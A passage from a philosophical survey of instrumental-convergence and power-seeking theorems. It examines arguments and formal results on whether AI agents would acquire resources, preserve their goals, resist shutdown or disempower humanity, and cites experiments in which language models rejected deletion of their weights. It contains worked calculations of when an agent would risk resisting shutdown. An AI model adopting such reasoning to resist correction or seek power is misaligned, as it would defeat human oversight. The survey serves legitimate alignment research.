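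An open world strengthens Bostrom's point in one respect, because new dangers to the paperclips can always appear and more resources might guard against them. But in such a world, acquiring and using resources can also create new dangers. A seemingly limited goal therefore doesn't guarantee limited behaviour, though we can't assume that the agent will never have enough resources.

### Whether a capable system must be a consistent maximiser

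Omohundro's argument for the consistency premise is known as the coherence argument. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They will travel in circles, paying for every trip and never ending up better off. Another agent who notices this can charge them for each leg, which philosophers call a money pump.

In the 2008 talk, Omohundro argued that markets and natural selection tend to remove inconsistencies that competitors are already exploiting. A self-improving system would also remove those that anyone might exploit later, if doing so didn't take too many resources. It would end up maximising expected utility, which means scoring every outcome, weighting each score by the outcome's probability, and choosing the action with the highest total.

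The theorem most often cited here comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that an agent's preferences fit expected-utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
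- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does so when each comes mixed with the same chance of a third prospect.
- **Continuity:** no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough probability can't offset it.

Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that exploitation does not appear in this theorem. Other results on Thornley's list either concern only an agent's beliefs or assume that its preferences are complete. Getting from "not exploitable" to "maximises expected utility" requires showing that violating each axiom exposes an agent to losses. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) offers money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, and weaker support for continuity.

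Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. An agent might prefer neither a Fabergé egg nor its long-lost wedding album, and still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg. This agent isn't indifferent between the egg and the album, because if it were, the extra dollar would make it prefer the egg. It has a preferential gap, which no expected-utility maximiser can have.

Such an agent can avoid being exploited by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. Suppose it starts with the egg and a dollar. It may swap them for the album, since it doesn't prefer either. If it then swapped the album for the egg alone, it would end up a dollar poorer. Under this policy it keeps the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar it gave up. Refusing the second swap doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg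 to the album.

A commenter on Thornley's post replied that theorems always have conditions, and that critics had already questioned the assumption of complete preferences. The commenter agreed that coherence theorems alone can't establish that AI is dangerous, but thought other arguments could show why AI systems will have goals. Even *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which defends a form of instrumental convergence, simply assumes expected-utility maximisation and questions the argument from exploitation.

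The philosopher Adam Bales makes a more practical objection in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025). An agent loses nothing to a money pump unless someone has the knowledge, the means and the wish to run it. Similarly, Bostrom had argued that an agent loses little by having inconsistent beliefs if it doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers or if it refuses all bets. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that could go into something more valuable.

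A company board that decides by majority vote, for example, can have circular preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. If Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many companies still decide by majority vote despite fierce competition, presumably because the inconsistency rarely harms them much.

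Bales also argues that knowing that a system maximises expected utility tells us nothing until we know something about its goal, because an observer who is free to choose the goal can describe any behaviour as maximising something. For example, an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back seems inconsistent, but it may want a banana at one moment, a carrot at the next and an apple after that. Turner makes a closely related point about goals that score whole histories, for which convergence also disappears.

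Developers might make AI systems more consistent without any threat of exploitation. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes checking a language model's answers to invented choice problems against axioms of this kind and penalising violations during training. The method, which needs no human labels, could make the premise about consistency true of some systems, but the axioms don't determine what those systems would want.

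An open world contains more agents who might exploit a system's inconsistent preferences, which gives the system more reason to be consistent. But consistency is also harder to achieve there, because new outcomes keep arising that the system has never had to compare, and exact maximisation over a detailed picture of the world is computationally intractable. Thornley's policy also has trouble in an open world, because the proof that the policy never conflicts with an agent's preferences assumes that the agent knows in advance which trades it will face.

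Strict maximisation is therefore less plausible in an open world, but the argument doesn't require it. Turner and Tadepalli's results already cover many agents that don't maximise, and a system only needs to be consistent enough to carry out a plan to acquire resources.

### When more resources are worth the cost

Informal arguments often include the qualifier "other things equal". In a 2025 essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith conceded that earlier discussions, including Carlsmith's own, had left this qualifier too vague. Besides showing that an AI system has some incentive to seek power, anyone making the argument has to compare the system's best plan for doing so with its best alternative.

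Carlsmith's framework translates roughly into a formula. Let p be the probability that the attempt succeeds, S the value of success to the system, F the value of failure, C how much it dislikes what it must do along the way, and N the value of its best alternative. Then seeking power is better when

p × S + (1 − p) × F − C > N.

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal from the company by hacking its payment system. Suppose that successful theft is worth 1, failed theft is worth 0, and staying honest and keeping the job is worth 0.8. Suppose also that the employee's distaste for theft lowers the value of stealing by 0.05. Stealing is then the better choice only if it has more than an 85% chance of success. If failure means prison and is worth −1, the threshold rises to 92.5%. The money would be useful to the employee in either case.

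Many classic arguments can skip these details because they assume a superintelligence that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. In the formula, p is then close to 1, and C is close to 0 because the system can choose a method it doesn't mind. Taking over is therefore better whenever S is even slightly greater than N. Carlsmith finds such an advantage disturbingly plausible if AI progress is very fast. He also considers it far from certain, because slightly weaker AI systems would already exist and could help guard against the new one.

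Bostrom had a separate reason to expect that expansion would take few resources: a single self-reproducing space probe could start an expansion across much of the universe, with almost nothing more needed for each further star system. An agent that discounts the future may still have reason to expand. If a probe launched t years from now will use resources worth c and yield resources worth b soon after, discounting multiplies both values by about γ^t, so the launch remains worthwhile whenever b is greater than c.

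Bostrom allowed that agents without such technology may often find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the effort, and that the same may be true of agents whose rivals have similar power and might retaliate. An open world offers more things to acquire and more uses for them, but it makes the effort and risk of acquiring them harder to foresee. The premise that acquiring more is worth the effort and risk is most plausible for an agent far stronger than everyone around it, and much less plausible for one whose rivals are about as strong.

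### From a useful plan to an actual one

An optimal agent in an MDP never overlooks a good plan, but a real system has to think of the plan first. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to recognise more of their instrumental reasons, which is why the thesis concentrates on superintelligence. Carlsmith adds that a system might never consider plans for gaining power, even ones it would have liked, and that it might abandon a plan halfway as its priorities shift. Carlsmith's earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* also assumes that the system judges its chances of success reasonably well.

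An open world makes this harder. The system has little evidence about whether an untried plan will work, and the situation may change before the plan is complete. But there may be many routes to the same resources, and the system needs to find only one. The premise becomes more plausible as the system becomes more capable, but not just because the world is open.

An agent may not act on a plan even if the plan is good. Sharadin argues that the step from "useful" to "a reason to act" needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that two leading accounts, based on probability and on fit, do not support Bostrom's conclusion. Whether an action counts as promoting a goal depends on the alternative an observer compares it with. For a mathematician trying to prove a theorem, spending a month raising money for computers might be better than doing nothing but worse than spending that month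 on the proof.

Thorstad's distinction between what is useful and what agents pursue applies here as well. A system with several goals may find more resources useful and still not take them, because it cares about the people who own them. The strength of such concerns depends on the system's training and can't be determined just from the world being open-ended.

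## The view that the results say little about real AI systems

Several philosophers accept the theorems as mathematics but doubt that they reveal much about the AI systems people will build. Most of their doubts would remain even if someone extended the proofs to open-ended worlds, because those doubts concern the inference from "power would be useful" to "this system will take power from people".

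Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims of increasing strength:

- Goal realisation: certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Goal pursuit: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: many are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

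Most people want money, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because the prospect doesn't appeal to them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without destroying its competitors, because it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Warnings about an AI takeover are only warranted if AI systems would pursue their goals in ways that cause a catastrophe.

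### What counts as promoting a goal

Bostrom's argument about resources assumes that acquiring extreme amounts of them promotes almost any goal. Sharadin asks what "promotes" means here. The obvious definition, that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, doesn't specify the baseline for comparison.

One candidate is the probability of success just before the agent acts. Sharadin tests it with the example of Artie, an academic who wants tenure. He has a 95% chance of tenure if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes sporadically and 0.1% if he never publishes. Artie is conscientious and will probably publish regularly, so his overall chance before he acts is about 91%. Publishing sporadically would lower it to 75%, so on this account it works against his goal, even though it gives him a far better chance than never publishing.

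Sharadin's remedy is to name the alternative every time. For example, publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal when the alternative is never publishing, but not when it is publishing regularly.

Bostrom's premise must then also specify what acquiring resources is being compared with. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but this is alarming only if those are the agent's only options. Sharadin compares it to learning that eating people rather than poison would help Brett get almost anything he wants. A preference for extreme over moderate resources would be alarming, but many goals don't support it. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

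On the other leading account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. If an agent wants to count the grains of sand on a beach, counting each grain promotes that goal, but owning more resources does not by itself. This account gives Sharadin less support, because it also seems to exclude many ordinary means, and its defenders usually combine it with an account based on probability.

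A defender of Bostrom can answer that open-ended goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, always benefit from more resources. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. Pursuing vast resources is also harder than having them, and it can fail in worse ways.

A better answer is to drop the word "promote". An agent that maximises expected utility compares its options with each other, so it needs no baseline. The agents in Turner and colleagues' theorems do this, so Sharadin's objection damages the informal argument more than the proofs. But without "promote", the informal argument loses its main attraction, its generality. Anyone who adopts this answer must compare plans as Carlsmith does, and the result depends on the goal and the risks.

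### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow examines goal pursuit by imagining a superintelligent, perfectly rational agent called Sia, whose desires nobody knows. A function D gives each possible world W a number, D(W), which measures how well that world would satisfy her. A world includes Sia's own actions, so she can care about how she reaches a result as well as the result itself. For example, if she loves calculating pi, she may not want to stop to seize more computers.

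Gallow treats D as random, under three conditions. Every world has the same average value, μ. Each world's value is as likely to be a given amount above μ as below it. Knowing the value of one world tells us nothing about the value of another.

It follows that for any two acts A and B, Sia is as likely to prefer A as B, even if A is taking over the world and B is gardening. Every set of desires that favours A has an equally likely mirror image that favours B, in which each world's value is the same distance from μ but on the other side. With three or more acts, though, Sia can be more likely to prefer some acts over all the others, and Gallow finds three biases.

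Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. If an act leads to one world for certain, its expected utility can be very high or very low. If it could lead to many worlds, good and bad values tend to cancel out. When all the values follow the same normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

√( Σ P(W)² ),

where P(W) is the probability of world W given the act. This equals 1 for a certain result and 1/2 for an even chance of four worlds. An act with a certain result is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

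She also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them and then certainly choose a. Changing them is best only if the world it leads to is worth more than both worlds she could reach by keeping them. If all three values come from the same distribution, this happens one time in three, so she keeps her desires two times in three.

Finally, Sia tends to choose acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose she sees one prize a day, and the game ends when she takes one. With five prizes of random value, the first is the best in one case out of five, so she waits in the other four. With a hundred prizes, she waits in 99 cases out of 100.

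These results support one item on Bostrom's list, keeping the same goal. Gallow accepts that this may make Sia unlikely to let people shut her down to change her desires. The biases support the rest of the list much less. Sia can't foresee what she would choose after enhancing her mind, so enhancement may leave more to chance. A plan to eliminate humanity depends on how people respond, which is hard to predict. A future without people may also give her fewer choices, because other agents keep forcing decisions on her.

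A bias towards more choices is not a bias towards survival either. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again whenever she survives. If the game has at most five rounds, she has six possible plans, and five of them begin with pulling the trigger. If she is equally likely to adopt any of the six and then sticks to her plan, she will probably start by risking her life.

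Even if an AI system really is biased toward an act, it may still be unlikely to do it. For example, someone who has to name a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to pick either.

### How far the replies to Gallow go

One reply is that a superintelligence could get resources at very little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can call Sia's costs low without assuming something about her desires. That holds for whether she minds deceiving people, but the time and energy a plan requires also depend on her abilities.

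A more serious reply came from a commenter on *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of Gallow's paper. The commenter argued that more control over the future would be very valuable for the vast majority of random desires, so most agents would improve their technology and gather resources early and use them later.

Gallow replied that two biases have opposite effects here. If gaining power opens up more choices, more plans begin with gaining power, but those plans are also less predictable. Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger. An open-ended world could strengthen both, since it offers more choices later and makes long plans harder to predict.

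The reader answered that a result about whole plans doesn't carry over to their first steps. Sia is equally likely to prefer a plan of a million small changes to the world or one that first improves technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. But nearly all of the best plans might still begin by improving technology.

The reader also proposed a case in which neither bias applies, because better technology makes each change larger without adding choices. In this case, whether Sia wants the technology depends on how her desires for different outcomes are related. Suppose she can turn a dial by one notch in either direction, or fetch a tool and turn it by ten. If the four final positions have independent random values, she needs the tool to reach the best one only half the time. If she instead wants the dial as far as possible to one side, she always needs the tool.

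Another reader argued that agents will in practice value similar worlds similarly, contrary to Gallow's third condition. This is plausible, and it makes convergence on technology and resources more likely than Gallow's model suggests. But it is an assumption about what agents want, so the conclusion no longer follows just from the fact that they want something.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) does not use distributions over goals. It treats people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the resulting incentive from premises about persistence. It concedes Gallow's point that knowing the direction of an incentive but not its size isn't enough to predict what the agent will do.

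### Resisting shutdown and disempowering people

The 2021 theorems most clearly support the claim that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that this is the wrong claim for an argument about catastrophe. If an agent already had a goal whose achievement would disempower humanity, the theorems would give a reason to doubt that people could turn it off. But the theorems give no reason to think that the agent would have such a goal. Thorstad calls this problem premise shifting.

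One could argue that an agent that wants to keep its options open might take resources, both to gain more options and to stop people from closing off the ones it has. Thorstad replies that disempowering people can also remove options, as Gallow argued, and that an agent can value options but not enough to cause a catastrophe.

The other argument is that Turner and colleagues proved a result about POWER, which measures how well placed an agent is to achieve a range of goals. An agent can have a great deal of POWER without controlling anyone, and might seek it for a benign goal such as saving the whales.

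Thorstad is right about what the 2021 theorems prove, but resistance to shutdown would be serious even without a takeover, because people could no longer correct a system whose goal was even slightly wrong. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model also covers more than resistance to shutdown, since its agent takes resources from regions it doesn't care about.

Thorstad suggests that designers might prevent such behaviour in fairly simple ways. For example, the agent could estimate the probability that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by the square of that probability. An act with a 10% probability would keep only 1% of its utility. This works only if designers can make the agent adopt the rule and estimate the probability accurately, and if the original utility isn't so large that 1% of it is still enough to make the agent choose the act.

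### From reassigned goals to trained agents

Thorstad's other main objection is to the counting of goals. In the eight-state example, suppose an agent gives shutdown a value of 3, L1 and L2 a value of 2, R1 and R2 a value of 1, and everything else 0. It will shut itself down. If we swap the values of shutdown and R2, the agent will go right instead, and if we swap those of shutdown and L1, it will go left. Most reassignments lead away from shutdown, but the original agent acts only on its own values.

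The count therefore matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the reassigned goals. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Thorstad considers a choice between helping an old lady cross the street and robbing her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would favour robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become a robber.

If more crimes are added, so that the options are to help, rob, blackmail or murder her, with values of 1, −100, −150 and −500, then 18 of the 24 reassignments of those values favour a crime, but that doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

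An AI system likewise gets its goals from training, not from a random shuffle. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent system with imperfect training could still learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. To illustrate this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence of how a system would act, because a system can recognise the right act without being motivated to do it.

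Krakovna and Kramar's result is the best reply, because it counts only goals that fit the training data. Each of these goals would have made the same behaviour optimal in training, so they aren't remote possibilities like a taste for robbery. This reply is more relevant in an open-ended world, which keeps producing situations that training did not cover.

But the reply assumes that training leaves the values of new states largely unconstrained. If agents value similar states similarly, the value of a new state will depend largely on the values of the familiar states it resembles, and many reassignments of value become implausible. A system that has learned to avoid harming people in thousands of settings may well avoid harming them in a new one.

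Learned goals sometimes carry over badly to new settings. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that none fails nearly as badly as catastrophic goal pursuit would require.

One can also defend the count as a way of reasoning under ignorance. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which partly defends instrumental convergence, uses random goals to represent what an observer should believe when they know nothing about an agent's goals. Such an observer has no reason to think the agent prefers one outcome to another, so they should consider every reassignment equally probable. This defense requires no claim about how training works. The old lady example doesn't refute it, because someone who knew nothing about Thorstad or about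 human beings might reasonably expect a crime.

This defence weakens as the observer learns more about a system. Developers choose its training data and rewards and watch how it behaves, which makes some reassignments more probable than others. The count also depends on how the observer divides up the outcomes. Thorstad shows this with the Dreamland Problem, which replaces the single shutdown state with many harmless ones. One commenter on *Instrumental Convergence?* argued that the only non-arbitrary way to weight goals is by how often actual training produces them. The theorems don't include those frequencies, so evidence about a particular system's training and behaviour should count for more than the share of reassigned goals.

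## A middle view, and the parts a general proof would need

The philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a position between the defenders and the critics of instrumental convergence. The proofs in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* support the thesis on some natural definitions of power, but show why we can't always use power to predict what an agent will do. They assume much less about the environment than the proofs by Turner and colleagues, so they are probably the best starting point for a theorem about changing, open-ended worlds.

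### Decision trees, lotteries and random goals

Tarsney replaces the MDP with a decision tree. At a choice node the agent picks a branch, and at a chance node each branch has a fixed probability. Every path ends in an outcome after finitely many steps. The agent's goal is a utility function that gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, with no rewards along the way and no discounting.

A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every choice node, and it may have the agent choose at random. Once the strategy is fixed, the outcome depends only on chance, so each strategy produces a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. An agent that maximises expected utility cares only about which lotteries it can get. Tarsney therefore defines power by comparing sets of achievable lotteries.

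For example, suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C, and an AI system's operators want to switch it off. If they switch it off, the three outcomes are equally likely. If the system stays on, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. It can also choose at random which outcome to raise, which brings the probabilities back to 1/3 each. Staying on therefore lets the system get the same probabilities as shutdown, as well as many others.

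To represent ignorance about the agent's goal, Tarsney draws its utility function at random, under three conditions:

- Symmetry: swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a goal more or less probable.
- Regularity: every region of the space of possible goals has some positive probability.
- Non-uniformity: the agent has probability zero of valuing all outcomes equally, since such an agent would in effect have no goal.

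Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. But under symmetry, an observer still can't assume that the agent's utilities for two similar outcomes will be closer together than its utilities for two very different ones.

The results concern a choice between two positions and come in three strengths. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution of goals that meets the three conditions.

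### Four definitions of power

| Definition | Position X gives more power than Y when | A random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers all of Y's lotteries and at least one more | is more likely to choose X |
| Interiority | all of Y's lotteries lie inside X's set, away from its edge | chooses X with probability 1 |
| Inclusion with relabelling | inclusion holds after some exchange of outcomes in Y's lotteries | is at least as likely to choose X |
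| Interiority with relabelling | interiority holds after some exchange of outcomes in Y's lotteries | is more likely to choose X |

In the proof for inclusion, no goal can make Y better than X, because an agent at X can get any lottery that Y offers. We then need some goals that make X strictly better. X offers at least one lottery that Y does not. Since an agent can randomise between strategies, Y's lotteries form a convex set, and by a standard theorem in geometry, a flat boundary separates the extra lottery from that set. The boundary corresponds to a goal that values the extra lottery above everything in Y. Goals close enough to this one also make X strictly better, and by regularity, these goals together have positive probability. Agents with any other goal either prefer X too or are indifferent and toss a coin, so X is more likely overall.

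Suppose the system in the example could raise only the probability of A. Agents that value A above the average of B and C would choose to stay on, and the rest would be indifferent. If the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, each group contains half the agents. If indifferent agents stay on half the time, a random agent stays on three times in four.

If Y's lotteries all lie in the interior of X's set, only an agent that values all outcomes equally is indifferent between X and Y. Any other agent does strictly better at X, because it can start from its best lottery in Y and shift a little probability from an outcome it values less to one it values more. In the original example, every agent that isn't indifferent wants to stay on, because it can then raise the probability of its favourite outcome from 1/3 to 1/2.

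Such an agent will also take some risk to gain power. Scale the goal so that the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one m. Shutdown is then worth (1 + m)/3 and staying on is worth (2 + m)/4. If resisting shutdown has a probability p of causing the agent's worst outcome, it resists when

(1 − p) × (2 + m)/4 > (1 + m)/3.

The agent accepts any risk below 1/3 if m is 0, below 1/5 if m is 1/2, and below 1/9 if m is 1. A 10% risk would not deter any agent in this example, whatever its goal.

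Gallow warned that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that simple results can still be informative, and that such results cover several of the aims on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery (a probability distribution over outcomes) left, and a surviving agent could often get the same one by doing nothing. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it. The case for money and computing power is weaker, because it assumes that they help with every goal.

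Interiority is demanding, however, because it requires that the agent in the weaker position be unable to rule out any outcome. If shutdown leads to one outcome for certain, as in the eight-state example, staying on cannot beat it in this sense, because an agent that likes that outcome best gains nothing by staying on. The outcomes also must not include how the agent reached them. If "A with the system running" and "A with the system off" count as different outcomes, neither position offers any of the other's lotteries. Gallow's possible worlds include the agent's own acts, so they never overlap in the way inclusion requires.

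Relabelling allows comparisons between positions that lead to different outcomes, much as the swap argument does, but simple inclusion then guarantees less. In Tarsney's example, one option gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping A and B in the first option's lottery gives (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which the second option includes along with another lottery, so the second option gives more power. Yet a random agent is equally likely to choose either option, because agents that prefer A to B choose the first and those that prefer B to A choose the second. The additional lottery only benefits agents that would have chosen the second option without it.

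Interiority with relabelling restores the bias towards power. If a goal changes gradually from ranking the smaller set of lotteries above its relabelled copy to ranking the copy higher, at some point it ranks the two equally. At that point, it ranks the larger set, which surrounds the copy, above both. Goals slightly to one side of this point still rank the smaller set above its copy, but they rank the larger set above either. Because of these goals, more goals rank the larger set above the smaller one than the reverse, when the split would otherwise be even.

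### Why the environment can change

These proofs still hold when the dynamics change, because no node in a tree has to repeat an earlier one. A bridge can be open on one branch and washed out on a later one, and the same action can have new effects at every step. Tarsney's results, unlike Turner and colleagues' first theorem, compare only the final lotteries, so the routes to them don't have to follow any regular pattern.

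The modeller still has to write every change into the tree in advance, with its probability. Symmetry and regularity are also conditions on goals over a finite list of outcomes, so we can't use them to predict what happens when an unlisted outcome appears.

The theorems assume the agent is certain that its utilities will never change and that it will keep maximising them. No branch leads to an agent with a different goal, so the theorems can't show whether it would resist such a change. The usual informal argument is that it would, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

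The tree can represent other agents only as chance nodes, with fixed probabilities for what they do. One agent can also gain power without another losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but would each accept anyone's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and won't defer to each other, Tarsney expects one agent's power to come at least partly at the expense of others', but leaves the proof to future work.

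An agent might also dislike seeking power in itself. Tarsney concedes that this would rule out the results that hold with probability 1, since a strong enough aversion can outweigh any benefit. The weaker results might still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it.

### A choice that power cannot predict

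Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions is convergent, even in the weak sense, if it must also make strictly higher-ranked positions strictly more likely. The proof compares two abilities, and three outcomes are enough to illustrate it.

With the first ability, the agent can remove one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. With the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the other two with 1/5 each. If we scale the goal as before, the outcomes are worth 1, m and 0. An agent with the first ability will remove the worst outcome, for an expected value of (1 + m)/2. An agent with the second will raise the probability of the best outcome, for an expected value of (3 + m)/5.

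| Goal | Value of removing | Value of boosting |
|---|---|---|
| One bad outcome (m = 1) | 1 | 4/5 |
| In between (m = 1/3) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| One good outcome (m = 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please, with only one bad outcome, prefers to remove because it mainly wants protection from that outcome, while an agent that is hard to please, with only one good outcome, prefers to boost because that gives it the best chance of getting it. Both kinds of goal are compatible with complete ignorance about which outcome is good or bad. A random agent will therefore almost certainly remove if nearly all the probability is on goals with one bad outcome, and almost certainly boost if nearly all of it is on goals with one good outcome.

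We can get a definite prediction by assuming more about the distribution. If the utilities are independent and uniform, m is above 1/3 with probability 2/3, so two-thirds of agents prefer to remove. But that figure depends on the distribution we assume, and ignorance alone doesn't justify choosing that one.

A numerical measure of power doesn't avoid the problem. Tarsney considers a measure that averages the highest probability the agent can give to each set of outcomes. With three outcomes, the ability to remove an outcome scores higher than the ability to boost one (about 0.69 versus 0.65), even though every agent with a single good outcome would rather boost.

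Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a similar ordering for MDPs, in which one state gives at least as much power as another if every goal can be achieved at least as well from it. This leaves many pairs of states unranked, such as being wealthy but housebound and being poor but able to travel, because each has advantages the other lacks. Oberman points out that numerical measures that respect this ordering, including POWER, can disagree only about the unranked pairs. But an ordering that makes no assumptions about how likely each goal is can't show that most goals favour power when some do not.

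### Why near-absolute power is different

Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that has it can get its best possible outcome, whether it is easy or hard to please, so no agent would do better in another position. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because slightly changing the available lotteries only slightly changes their expected utility.

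Suppose an agent with near-absolute power can give any one of the three outcomes a probability of 98%, leaving 1% for each of the others. This position contains all the lotteries from the boosting ability in its interior, so every agent with a real goal prefers it to boosting. It does not contain the lotteries from the removing ability, because the agent can't rule out any outcome. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the other two at 1 expects 0.99 from near-absolute power and 1 from removing the bad outcome, so it still prefers to remove.

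The incompleteness result therefore still partly applies to near-absolute power, but the exceptions matter much less. No position beats near-absolute power by more than 0.02 for any goal, while near-absolute power beats removing by 0.48 for an agent with one good outcome. If the utilities are independent and uniform, about 98% of agents prefer near-absolute power to removing.

This comparison leaves out what the agent must risk to get such power. Tarsney allows that an agent may decline to seek power if its prospects are already good or if doing so has serious drawbacks. In a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to absolute power and pursuing it is dangerous, the thesis may be of little help in predicting what AI agents will do. Cappelen and colleagues suggest strengthening such results by assuming more about the agent's circumstances. If people keep destroying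 and replacing AI systems, taking what they produce and frustrating their goals, those systems have less to lose by seeking power.

Tarsney remarks that exact probabilities may not matter much for safety, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming enough. It would be more useful to know how often such an agent would try when it is unlikely to succeed and would lose a lot by failing. That requires a well-supported probability distribution over its goals and an account of the risks.

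### What a general proof still lacks

A theorem about changing, open-ended worlds that contain the agent would need at least six things that the existing results don't supply together.

1. **A treatment of changing dynamics that includes the costs of waiting.** A decision tree can include a door that will close, but the theorems don't show in general how quickly an agent's options shrink while it gathers power, or when it should stop and use them.

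2. **A solution concept for rivals who adapt.** This is a rule for what several agents will do when each is reasoning about the others. One approach is to count only what an agent can guarantee against the worst possible opponent, as Oberman does for a person who relies on an AI adviser. It avoids having to predict the opponent, but it ignores any chance that the opponent will cooperate.

3. **A way to compare sets of options without a list.** Economists have studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) credits David Kreps with the pioneering model, from 1979, in which people have a "desire for flexibility". In later work that *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) reviews, people who are less aware of the relevant circumstances prefer more flexible menus. But the basic menu model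 still starts from a given set of items.

4. **A rule for what counts as the same agent.** *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that a stolen copy of a model's weights, the numbers that it learned in training, may or may not count as the original agent's escape. That depends on whether all copies are one agent and whether the agent also includes things such as shared memory. AI systems themselves may not settle the matter consistently. In experiments in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), four of five models rejected deletion of their weights more often after training to identify with the weights alone than after training to identify with the weights and their tools together.

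5. **A model of an agent inside its world.** AIXI, a well-known mathematical ideal of a learning agent, doesn't provide one. Meulemans and colleagues point out that its guarantees cover a class of environments that excludes any world containing another AIXI. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, instead model the agent as a program that the environment itself runs, so the agent is always smaller than its world. But they study one objective, which rewards the agent for continuing to adapt, and do not ask what most goals would favour.

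6. **A link from training to goals.** Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, don't draw goals at random. Their agent maximises an imperfect proxy for its designers' preferences, and they give conditions under which this leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about those preferences. They allow infinitely many outcomes, but they assume that the agent really does adopt the proxy as its goal. A proof about trained systems would have to establish that step and show how far the learned goal departs from the intended one. As Thorstad notes, a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but that error alone gives us no reason to expect it to disempower anyone.

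## Does keeping options open still pay when the world changes?

A general proof would have to cover worlds that change while the agent gathers power. An environment is non-stationary if the same action in the same situation has different effects at different times. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) replaces the stationary MDP's p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of next state s′ and reward r given state s and action a, with pₜ(s′, r | s, a), which can vary with the time step t. The agent then needs a separate rule for choosing actions at each time step.

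*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which an agent can stay where it is and get no reward, or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, and every later step in the trap gives a reward of −1. If the game ends after a fixed number of steps, the agent should stay put until the last step and then jump, but if it can't tell how much time is left, it does best never to jump.

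### What a clock does to the theorems

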